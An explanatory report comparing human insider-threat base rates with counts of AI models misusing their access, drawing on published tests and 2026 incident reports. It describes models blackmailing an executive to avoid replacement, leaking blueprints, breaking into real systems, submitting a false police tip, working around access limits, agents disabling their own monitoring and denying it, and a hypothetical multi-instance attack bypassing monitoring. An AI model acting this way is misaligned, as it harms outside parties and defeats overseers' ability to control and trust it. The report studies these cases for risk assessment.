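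In response, the coalition posted armed guards at joint activities and temporarily restricted joint operations. The Afghan authorities re-vetted their forces and removed hundreds of soldiers. Attacks fell by 70 percent in 2013. Coalition troop numbers also fell by 22 percent, and contact with Afghan forces fell by more than that because the coalition was handing over the fighting. With these changes happening together, nobody can say how much the new vetting reduced attacks. Still, the figures show that the rate among people who had already passed some vetting can rise sixfold in two years and then fall by more than two-thirds in one.

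### Why organizations misjudge their own staff

Even organizations with dangerous materials can be too confident in their employees. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects mistakes from nuclear facilities and other guarded places. In one case of sabotage, someone detonated explosives on the steel head of a reactor's pressure vessel, apparently to send a message to management. The guide also reports that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Guards and fences keep most outsiders away, so insiders would commit most thefts even if very few employees were dishonest. The finding therefore doesn't show that nuclear workers often steal.

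Managers' most basic mistake is to assume that serious insider problems happen only in other organizations. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, kept Sikh bodyguards after the army stormed the Sikhs' holiest temple in 1984, although officials had wanted to remove them. Two of the bodyguards killed her that October. The low base rate of known spies encourages this mistake, since nearly all managers will retire believing their staff were completely loyal, whether or not they were.

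Bunn and Sagan also warn against relying on background checks or any other single measure, because insiders know the defenses and can plan around them. Leonid Smirnov, who worked at a Russian nuclear plant, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. He took amounts small enough to pass as normal losses, so the plant's accounting system missed the theft even though it worked as designed.

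Another of their lessons is that insiders conspire. Many facilities require two people to be present for sensitive work, on the assumption that both are unlikely to be dishonest. If one employee in 1,000 would steal, and employees decided independently, both members of a random pair would be willing only one time in a million. But people recruit their friends and relatives. Wood and Wiskoff found that 43 percent of American spies had partners or belonged to groups, and in SEI's data 11.5 percent of malicious insiders worked with at least one other insider. A two-person rule remains useful, but multiplying the two probabilities greatly exaggerates the protection it gives.

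Bad management can also lead to betrayal. Bunn and Sagan list disgruntlement and poor organizational culture among the risks that managers overlook, and NPSA's *Personnel Security* (2015) lists poor management, ineffective grievance processes and a weak security culture among the factors that make insider acts more likely. Nobody has measured how much fairer treatment would reduce betrayal, but an employer can more easily fix a grievance process than find the one employee in many thousands who will betray the organization.

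## Counting misuse of access by AI systems

Some AI models misuse their access almost every time in tests built to provoke misuse. Outside those tests, developers have found only a handful of serious cases in very large collections of logs. The test figures don't measure how often misuse happens in practice, and rates calculated from the logs differ by a factor of thousands depending on the denominator.

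### Blackmail at a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether 16 leading models from several companies would act against an organization that used them. Each model played "Alex", an agent that oversaw email at a fictional company and could send messages without anyone's approval. The researchers gave Alex a goal, usually to serve American interests. Alex learned from the emails that the company was moving away from that goal, that an executive named Kyle would replace Alex later that day with a model whose goals matched the company's new ones, and that Kyle was having an affair.

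Anthropic ran each model 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail Kyle in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 percent and GPT-4o in 15 percent. Llama 4 Maverick never did, although a small addition to its instructions raised its rate to 12 percent. In a second scenario, the model had access to a military contractor's blueprints, and someone claiming to work for a like-minded competitor asked for them. Every model leaked them in at least some runs.

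The blackmail scenario left the model few ways to protect its goal other than blackmail. Emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody could reach the chief executive or the board in time, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic's researchers designed it this way so that misbehavior would take one form and they could compare models. They also kept revising the prompts to make two of Anthropic's own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, more likely to misbehave.

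Removing the threat, the conflict over goals or both shows how much the result depends on them.

| Threat of replacement | Conflict over goals | Behavior | Average of the 16 models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Blackmail | 62% | 0–96% |
| Yes | No | Blackmail | 33% | 0–86% |
| No | Yes | Leaking blueprints | 60% | 4–100% |
| No | No | Either | Close to 0% | 0–1% |

With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was in one of Llama 4 Maverick's runs. This control condition is good evidence that the pressure caused the misbehavior, but weak evidence that models without such pressure are safe enough for sensitive work, because 100 runs are too few to detect a rare event. A model that misbehaved in 3 percent of runs would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 runs without misbehaving. To rule out a rate of one in a million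 with the same confidence, Anthropic would have needed about three million clean runs.

### Why 96 percent is not a frequency

The experiments measured how often a model misbehaves once it is in a particular situation. How often misuse happens in deployment also depends on how common the situation is:

misuse per run = share of runs with such a situation × chance of misuse in it

A 96 percent blackmail rate would mean 96 cases per million runs if one run in 10,000 put a model in Alex's position, and about 0.1 if one in ten million did. Nobody has measured what share of runs do. Anthropic thought its exact scenarios were unlikely ever to occur, and knew of no case of this kind in real deployments when it published the results.

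The chance of misuse also varies widely with the model's goal and instructions, so these experiments don't give a single probability that a model will betray its employer under pressure. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with eight different goals, each in conflict with its employer's, and it leaked blueprints in 2 to 84 percent of runs, depending on the goal. Telling it directly not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent.

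A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. In 500 further runs, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. The model stated that the situation was real in 107 runs and blackmailed Kyle in 59 of them (55 percent). It stated that it was in an evaluation in 324 runs and blackmailed him in 21 (6.5 percent). Tests may therefore understate real misbehavior, but Anthropic did not assign the model's view at random, so whatever led it to call the situation real may also have made blackmail more likely. A model's statements about its situation are also an imperfect record of how it reached its decision.

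### Newer models

According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic reports that no Claude model has resorted to blackmail in the original blackmail test since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. Anthropic also described substantial progress on the test in a 2026 follow-up.

Much of that progress could come from models recognizing a famous scenario. In the system card published with Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic did not give full results for an expanded version of the test (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often said that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behavior in a real emergency. A score of zero is therefore better than 96 percent, but it doesn't show that the underlying tendency is gone.

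Agents still misbehave in less familiar scenarios. The 2026 follow-up describes agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript. It can also be hard to say what counts as misconduct. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported a scenario in which Claude flagged a failed safety test and kept raising the alarm after a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop. A security officer might count that as an unauthorized disclosure, while someone worried about product safety might welcome it.

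Pistillo and colleagues point out that misbehavior in adversarial tests does not necessarily carry over to deployment. Developers have to search their logs to find out what models do outside scripted scenarios. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats adversarial tests, log searches, and audits that deliberately try to expose bad behavior as separate kinds of evidence, and describes each as incomplete.

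### Break-ins during security tests

The best published counts come from security evaluations in which models unexpectedly reached real computers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access (Fortune, 2026). A run is one session in which a model works on a task while the developer logs what it does.

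Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had compromised real systems. According to Virtualization Review (2026), these involved six runs, because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them. Each run was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional machine and retrieve a secret. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

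That search had missed a group of runs. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training sessions and the logs of subagents (helper agents that carry out part of a task). An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

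Anthropic found the first three incidents on 24 July, a day after it stopped its security evaluations to investigate. The earliest of them dated from April. The January incident took at least six months to find. That delay is much shorter than the 2.8 years for known American spies, but both figures depend on when somebody decides to look. Anthropic had the complete logs all along. A developer that has kept its logs and knows which ones to search can therefore count old cases far more thoroughly than an intelligence agency can.

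Incidents were much more common when Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 35 percent.

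### The October report on live websites

Most AI agents don't spend their time on hacking exercises, so milder misbehavior during ordinary web tasks may be more relevant to an employer. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published several cases of it in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company sorts them into four groups:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
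- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have.
- It worked around restrictions to get data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behavior much less serious than the break-ins.

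Most of the cases came from the review that began in July. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic first examined security evaluations, then extended the search to other runs with possible internet access, including tests that grade Claude on real-world tasks. It looked for more break-ins, found none, and only then searched for lesser cases. When it published, it was still reviewing a larger pool of transcripts and its own internal use of Claude. Rijo notes that Anthropic did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. The four groups therefore show what kinds of incidents happen, but they can't be used to calculate a rate.

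The case that drew the most attention took place on 18 July. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the page's form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

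The police knew nothing about the incident until Anthropic told them on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the event, which is an upper limit on how long it went undetected, because Anthropic must have found it somewhat earlier. A person who sent police a false tip might well be committing a crime, but the model more likely completed the form because completing things was its task, which makes this closer to negligence than to betrayal.

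### Counts from monitoring

OpenAI has also begun to publish individual cases. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports from the previous six months. According to *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026), the company found all six during training or evaluation. In one, an agent needed a source it could cite, so it uploaded files to the internet without asking the user. Without knowing the number of sessions, we can't tell from six reports whether such problems are very rare or common, and OpenAI may have published only some of the cases it found.

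Anthropic has come closer to giving rates. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a predecessor of Mythos 5), lists what the company's automated monitoring found. The unit of counting is the completion, which is one response from the model.

| Flagged behavior | Rate per million completions |
|---|---|
| Getting around a restriction | Under 100 |
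| Escalating a subagent's permissions | Under 100 |
| Clear dishonesty | Under 2 |
| Unauthorized data transfer | Under 2 |
| Overtly malicious action | None found |

These figures are the most useful of their kind because they separate bending a rule from dishonesty and from taking data. They also show how much test results and monitoring results can differ for the same model. In one set of tests, in which researchers had written the opening of the model's response, Mythos Preview took destructive actions 18 to 25 percent of the time. An analyst who took that result as a forecast of everyday conduct would be badly wrong, although the test and monitoring figures can't be compared directly because they cover different behaviors.

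### Choosing a unit of exposure

The natural unit for people is the person-year. AI models have no agreed equivalent, and each available unit has a drawback.

Completions are easy to count, but an employer cares about whole tasks, and one task can take hundreds of completions. Suppose a task takes 200, and the model gets around a restriction in 100 of every million completions, the top of Anthropic's range. If these events are independent, the share of tasks with at least one is

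1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰ = 2.0 percent

A rate that looks negligible per completion works out to 2 percent of tasks if each affected task contains one flagged completion. But flagged completions probably cluster, because a model may make repeated attempts to get past an obstacle. If each affected task contained ten flagged completions, the share of tasks affected would be only 0.2 percent. A developer could resolve this uncertainty by also publishing the number of affected tasks.

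Runs or tasks are better units to count for most purposes, since somebody has to decide each time whether to give a model the job. But runs vary widely in length. Each of the seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, while other runs may finish in minutes. A longer run gives the model more opportunities to misuse its access and more obstacles, so a rate taken mostly from short runs will be too low for long ones.

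A rate per hour accounts for differences in run length, but developers rarely publish hours. If the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search lasted an hour on average, the six affected runs come to 43 per million hours. If the average was ten hours, the rate is 4.3. At 2,000 hours per working year, that is between 8,500 and 85,000 per million working years. Comparing this range with the human rates relies on a guessed average run length and on the doubtful assumption that an hour of a model's work offers as many opportunities for misuse as an hour of a person's.

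An analyst should therefore count runs when judging whether to assign a task, and hours when estimating how much risk longer sessions add. Either count should cover only runs in which the model could have done the harm.

### A rate from the published numbers

Anthropic's searches and AISI's tests are enough for a worked example. The simplest calculation uses the first search:

3 incidents ÷ 141,006 runs = 21 per million runs

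6 affected runs ÷ 141,006 runs = 43 per million runs

Counting affected runs measures how likely a run is to go wrong. Counting incidents is safer for judging the role of chance, because the four attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 all came from one exercise and were hardly independent. Three incidents are consistent with a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8 incidents, or 4 to 62 per million runs.

Other choices of population give very different answers.

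| Cases | Population | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| 9 affected runs | 43 AISI runs of Mythos 5 | 209,000 |
| 6 affected runs | 141,006 evaluation runs with possible internet access | 43 |
| 7 affected runs | 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access | 0.76 |
| 7 affected runs | 481 million transcripts of all kinds | 0.015 |

The lower three rows describe almost the same events, yet the highest of their rates is nearly 3,000 times the lowest. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so including them in the denominator is like including people who were never at risk. Some transcripts were subagent logs, so one run could produce several. The 0.76 per million in the third row is about twice the rate of known espionage among cleared Americans, but the comparison is meaningless because one figure is per transcript and the other is per person-year.

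AISI's rate is almost 5,000 times the rate from Anthropic's first search. AISI tested only Mythos 5, which Anthropic found to be the most prone of the models it tested to attack outside parties or leave its test environment. AISI also deliberately left internet access on and counted any unsanctioned action that affected real people, while Anthropic counted only break-ins. In both cases the models ran without the security filters that Anthropic puts on its public products.

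Which row to use depends on the decision. Someone running Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with an open internet connection should start from AISI's 21 percent. Someone planning a varied program of security evaluations could start from 43 per million runs. None of the rows is a good starting point for an assistant that answers email or writes reports, because nearly all the known break-ins came from telling a model to attack something.

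### Separating error, workaround and concealed harm

A count is of little use to a security officer unless the cases are sorted by how deliberate they were. Most of the cases developers have published fall into three categories.

An error occurs when the model misunderstands its task or permissions. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that the company it was attacking was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of the session with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

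In a workaround, the model gets past a restriction to finish its task. Most of the October cases are workarounds. Anthropic calls this behavior "persistence", and it can be explained without a hidden aim. Concealed harm is misconduct that the model also tries to hide. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in any of its four break-ins. OpenAI has reported a case closer to concealed harm. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, one of which then denied it.

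Of the three categories, only concealed harm resembles espionage, and the published counts of it are very small. Comparing the total for all three with the number of known spies would therefore be misleading. The break-ins also differ from insider incidents because Claude harmed outside organizations rather than the one that had given it access. OpenAI's monitoring case is closer to an insider incident, if the agents acted deliberately.

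It is hard to judge whether a model misused its access deliberately, even when its written reasoning is available. In July Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Six weeks later, in September, the company had concluded from the same logs that Claude was disregarding strong evidence that it was not in a simulation, and it reclassified the behavior in all three cases as misaligned.

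Anthropic reached its new view partly by rerunning sessions from a chosen point with altered evidence, which investigators cannot do with a human suspect. Mythos 5 kept attacking when given clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. An unreleased research model had originally stopped its attack after realizing the systems were real, but it continued in most reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. Because a single log records only one of several things a model might have done, the share of reruns that end in harm is more informative than the original outcome in an important case.

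Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise that led to Mythos 5's break-in. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. By contrast, Claude Opus 4 misbehaved more in the blackmail test when it called the situation real. A model's statements about whether it is being tested are therefore a poor way to separate harmless cases from serious ones.

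### Allowing for missed cases

Every count so far includes only the cases that a search found. The correction for undetected spies works here too. A developer can measure the share of cases its monitor catches by running the monitor on sessions already known to contain misconduct.

Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught its three main incidents. One set, which looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness in the model's written reasoning, would have caught two. Taken at face value, that means multiplying a count from those monitors by 1.5 to estimate the true total. With only three cases, though, the true share caught could be anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent, so the multiplier could be anywhere from about 1 to 11. These monitors would also have missed the incident that Anthropic considers most serious. If monitors tend to miss the worst cases, a single multiplier will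 underestimate serious harm even when it gives the right total.

Anthropic's two searches are better evidence that few comparable break-ins remain undiscovered in the records it examined. The second search covered over 3,000 times as many transcripts as the first and found only the incident that the company already knew the first had missed. But both looked for cases of similar severity, and the initial scan could exclude a transcript with no obvious sign of internet access. Neither search covered customers' use of Claude.

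The count depends as much on the threshold for a case as on the monitor. When Anthropic lowered its threshold after finding no more break-ins, it found the false police tip and the other October cases. A developer that reports "no incidents" may have searched only for disasters. For readers to calculate a rate, a developer would have to publish the number of runs it searched, how many of them could have done harm, its definition of a case, the number of cases in each category, and the share of planted cases that its monitor caught. Anthropic has published several of these for its break-ins, but not for the October cases.

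## Deciding whether human rates apply to AI systems

The published counts of AI misuse come from a few developers and mostly from unusual tasks, so an organization planning to give a model access to its files may find none that fits its own use. Human rates are a poor substitute, even though they come from decades of cases, because people and models differ in ways that could raise or lower the rate by amounts nobody has measured. All instances of a model also share the same weights, so an average rate per instance is a bad guide to what will happen. Human rates are more useful as a benchmark for how much insider risk organizations already tolerate.

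### The case for the comparison

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) expanded their earlier commentary into a full comparison of human and AI insiders. They point out that their definition of an insider, a person who betrays trust, still works if "entity" replaces "person". They also find that the ways human insiders differ make sense for AI systems: how deliberately they act, whether an outsider directs them, how well they hide, when they turn against their organisation and how much they can access. For example, a model may behave well at first and go wrong later because well-meaning developers keep changing its prompts. Martin and Mercer liken this to an employee becoming disaffected.

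In their memorandum, Pistillo and colleagues reduce insider risk to two elements, authorized access and actions that can damage national security. They call the risk from AI models in government "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people, because the models now have that access and can take such actions.

*The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) makes a similar argument about position. Kim Philby headed the anti-Soviet counterintelligence section of Britain's MI6 while spying for the Soviet Union, so he could influence how his service understood its main adversary. An AI agent that chooses which reports an analyst reads has some of the same influence, even if it never steals anything.

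These are good reasons to include AI models in insider risk programs, but they don't show how often models misuse their access. One program can cover two risks even if the frequency of one doesn't help predict the frequency of the other. Pistillo and colleagues give no rates, and their definition covers mistakes as well as betrayal. Martin and Mercer acknowledge "profound differences" between people and AI, and they want to borrow methods from personnel security.

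Forecasting offers a better argument for borrowing the human rate. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, argues that forecasters do best when they start from a base rate and adjust it, even if the reference class fits only loosely. Critics object that this leads to "reference-class tennis", with each side choosing the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a high or low estimate relies on. An analyst could defend the human rate in the same way, since employees are the longest-studied example of trusted agents whose intentions an employer can't inspect.

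Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of catastrophe from superhuman AI using six reference classes, which did not include human insiders. One was defects in products such as cars and drugs. Products resemble AI models in a way that employees don't, because a design fault is present in every unit. The weighted average share of products with a serious defect was 2.3 percent, but the individual figures ranged from almost zero to 58.5 percent, and Freitas-Groff warns that such defects are probably quite unlike misalignment. An analyst who thinks of a model as an employee will start from between one and 50 in a million a year, while one who thinks of it as a product will start from a few in a hundred. The first figure is an annual rate and the second is a share of products, but the choice between these classes matters more than any later adjustment.

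### Researchers who have compared the two risks

Forecasts that start from the human insider rate are hard to find. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for guarding against its own AI agents. The roadmap puts insider threats at under 0.1 percent of human employees but, as a deliberate worst case for planning defenses, says they could be close to 100 percent of a company's AI agents. It also states that current models are not egregiously misaligned.

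Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* compares spies at AI companies with models that scheme, meaning they secretly work toward their own ends. It gives the argument that foreign governments will try to steal the technology roughly an 80 percent chance of being right, and the argument that models will scheme roughly a 25 percent chance.

An analyst can turn the 80 percent into a rate. Suppose it is the chance of at least one spy at a company with 5,000 staff over five years, or 25,000 person-years:

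−ln(1 − 0.80) ÷ 25,000 = 64 per million person-years

That is more than ten times the highest estimate for cleared Americans, which is believable for a company that is a prime target and vets its staff lightly. There is no equivalent calculation for the 25 percent. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that a model scheming in one context is also scheming in others, so dividing by the number of instances would be meaningless.

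### How each difference affects the rate

Differences in motive could make the AI rate higher or lower than the human rate. Graves writes that AI models do not betray anyone for money, ideology, coercion or ego, the motives behind most known American espionage. The AI rate would be close to zero if misuse required one of these motives, but models have misused their access simply to finish a task. According to Graves, Anthropic now attributes Claude's blackmail to stories the model had absorbed about AI systems that resist being shut down.

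The evidence on whether models have hidden aims of their own is weak. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, which generated great excitement and then failed. It concludes that the methods used to study scheming were not rigorous enough to support strong claims either way. Since then, models have broken into real systems, but those cases look more like recklessness than a concealed plan. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) checks a safety case for an AI coding agent against British guidance on human insiders, and notes that without a motivation, the routes to scheming may not arise.

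Screening models before deployment should lower the rate, at least for misconduct that tests can find. A developer can justify a very expensive audit of one model because the results apply to every instance, while no government could afford to study each clerk for months. Most human insiders also become disloyal after they are hired, whereas a model's weights normally stay fixed until the next update.

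However, a developer that keeps revising a model until it passes the tests may end up with one that is good at recognizing them. Graves describes an Anthropic tool that partly translates a model's internal activity into words. Its output suggested that two Claude models had identified situations as tests more often than their written answers indicated. Updates are also a problem because they replace the whole "workforce" at once with a model that has no track record. Graves recommends rechecking models regularly, as agencies do with cleared staff.

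The lack of punishment pushes the rate up for AI systems. Phuong and colleagues point out that the threat of dismissal or prosecution does not apply to an AI model, so companies need new defenses against things like data theft, which deterrence has done much to prevent. Nobody knows how many people with security clearances would spy if there were no penalty, so the human rate cannot be adjusted for this difference.

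It would be rash to count on a developer's ability to retrain or withdraw a model to deter it from misbehaving, since the threat of replacement made misconduct more common in Anthropic's blackmail tests. Training is a better way to build in restraint. According to Graves, Anthropic found that training models on the reasons for good conduct worked far better than training them on examples of it. Martin and Mercer suggest that deterrence can still work on people who might tamper with a model.

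Working faster raises an AI system's incident rate per year, but not necessarily its rate per task. If an instance does a year of human work every week, and each task is as risky as when a person does it, the instance will have 52 times as many incidents per year. The low estimate for companies, 15 deliberate incidents per million employee-years, would become 780 per million instance-years. Redwood Research adds that a model taking a very large number of actions can more easily hide a few harmful ones.

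Speed also helps defenders, because they can use AI to monitor AI. According to Phuong and colleagues, defenders can also check agents constantly and block their actions, which would ruin the morale of human employees. An analyst can remove much of the distortion by calculating rates per task instead of per year.

Testing and logging mainly affect how many cases stay hidden, and they should make that share lower for AI systems than for people. A developer can read a model's written reasoning and rerun its sessions, which an employer cannot do with a person. Redwood Research argues that catching a scheming model even once could help enormously, because the developer can then experiment on it, while the arrest of one spy may leave others undiscovered.

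In their RUSI commentary, however, Martin and Mercer predicted that AI insiders would be harder to find than human ones. Their later paper adds that a model's training data may include every known insider case. Anthropic's log searches so far suggest that AI insiders are not harder to find, but the models had not tried to hide the incidents those searches found. Graves reports a more worrying case, in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task while its internal activity showed it considering how to avoid detection. Phuong and colleagues concede that monitoring models would be much more like monitoring people if the models' reasoning stopped being readable, so the current advantage in detecting AI insiders may not last.

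Outsiders probably push the rate up for AI systems. A foreign intelligence service has to recruit people one at a time, and any of them may report the approach. An attacker can instead hide instructions in a web page or email that thousands of instances of an AI system will read. If 10,000 instances read the message and one in 1,000 obeys it, the attacker succeeds ten times. In guidance written with American, Canadian and other agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that AI agents can be misused or misappropriated. According to SecureWorld, the 2026 revision of CISA's insider threat guide, its first since 2020, also covers the manipulation of AI.

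Defenders can block a known attack for every instance at once, and a model that reads only trusted internal files is much harder for attackers to reach. Cases of manipulation also probably don't belong in a rate of betrayal, because a manipulated model is more like an employee who falls for a phishing email than like a spy, so they need a separate count.

An analyst can't rely on these effects to cancel out. Suppose each of the six differences could plausibly change the rate by a factor of ten in either direction. If they are independent, their combined uncertainty is about 2.4 powers of ten (√6), or a factor of roughly 280. A starting figure of one per million would become a range of 0.004 to 280 per million, which is of little use for deciding whether to give a model access.

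### Many instances, one set of weights

Even a perfectly adjusted rate per instance would leave out the most important difference. Suppose a company runs 100,000 instances of a model for a year, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing its access. If the instances are independent of one another,

expected incidents = 100,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 = 9.5 percent

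The company should expect an incident about once a decade, nearly always involving a single instance. Suppose instead that the instances all behave alike, and that each year there is a one-in-a-million chance that every one of them misuses its access. The average is still 0.1 incidents a year, but the company will almost certainly never have an incident, and if it does, all 100,000 instances will be involved.

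Human insiders come much closer to acting independently. Some recruit friends and relatives, but even John Walker's spy ring had only four members. With AI, a few sets of weights may do the work of a large population. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the "AI 2027" forecast, said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that if up to five companies each ran one to three leading models in a million copies, there would be "basically 10 minds" making almost every decision.

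Neither extreme is realistic. Instances receive different inputs, and chance affects their output even when the inputs are the same. In the British test of Claude Mythos 5, the model went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs, although all the runs used the same weights. More plausibly, a model may have a flaw that only occasionally leads to misuse. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the model has such a flaw and that, if it does, each instance has a one-in-10,000 chance of misusing its access in a year.

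| How the risk is shared | Average incidents per year | Chance of at least one | Average number if there are any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances are independent | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.05 |
| 1% chance of a flaw that affects one instance in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.0% | 10 |
| All instances act together | 0.1 | 0.0001% | 100,000 |

The average is the same in every row, but the right preparations differ. If the instances' risks are independent, a company needs investigators who can handle one case at a time. If the instances might act together, it needs a way to stop them all at once and keep operating without them.

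Some flaws would make the instances act almost in unison. Martin and Mercer mention experiments in which researchers trained models to become malicious on a certain date, which every instance would reach at the same time. Later safety training failed to remove the behavior.

Several instances could also each do a small part of the harm, and there is no natural way to count that harm in a rate per instance. Phuong and colleagues describe a hypothetical three-stage attack. One instance, assigned to work on the company's software for running models, inserts a weakness that lets others bypass monitoring. A second instance notices the weakness and starts an unmonitored job disguised as an experiment. A third, inside that job, plans a larger attack.

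Shared weights also make it risky to use one copy of a model to check another. An employee picked at random to review a spy's work is very unlikely to be a spy too, but two copies of a model can fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested two copies of a small language model on 18,000 tasks. Of the tasks that at least one copy failed, both failed 90 percent. With that much overlap, if each copy failed on 10 percent of tasks, both would fail on about 9.5 percent, compared with 1 percent if their failures were independent. These were ordinary failures to follow rules, and betrayal might be more or less correlated.

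Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly. Choosing that model from a different provider did not reduce it further. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance, so the number of providers can overstate how varied a set of models is.

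Engineers encountered this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Other researchers repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, and again found many shared failures. Across many pairs of models, errors also become more alike as the models become more capable. A company that mixes models should therefore expect some protection, but less than independent models would provide, and that protection may shrink each year.

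Safeguards can share weaknesses too. If ten safety techniques each had a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance of all ten failing would be one in ten billion if their failures were independent, but 10 percent if they were perfectly correlated. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) therefore argues that a technique with unusual weaknesses can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances as the rest.

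### How much a clean record proves

A long period without incidents looks reassuring, and a simple rule gives a limit on how reassuring it should be. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, makes that chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

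Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the true risk is probably below one in 1,000. The rule is a good approximation when there are more than about 30 observations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, adds that readers who see "no events" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

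Suppose companies had run ten models, each with 100,000 instances, for a year without any deliberate misuse of access. (Real models have a worse record.) That is a million instance-years, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 per million, well within the range for cleared Americans.

But this treats every instance as a separate trial. If the question is whether the next model will have a flaw that leads to misuse, the trials are models, and there have been only ten. With so few, the exact formula is better than the approximation:

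1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26 percent

The clean record therefore can't rule out a 26 percent chance that a new model has such a flaw. Running a billion instances of each of the ten models would provide more evidence about those ten, but the upper limit for a new model would still be 26 percent.

The figure of 3 per million covers only how often those ten models misused their access in the work they were doing. A company that keeps using one of them for the same work can rely on that model's own 100,000 clean instance-years, which give an upper limit of 30 per million. It loses much of that assurance if it updates the model. The same is true if it gives the model new powers, because a flaw may appear only when the model has something worth misusing.

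The 26 percent is an upper limit, so it shouldn't be used as a best guess. An analyst who started by treating every possible risk from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely would put the chance of a flaw in the next model at 1 in 12, or about 8 percent. Someone with good reasons to think such flaws are rare would give a lower figure. An analyst can also choose a different confidence level, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends for small medical trials. At 80 percent confidence, the limit for ten clean models is 15 percent.

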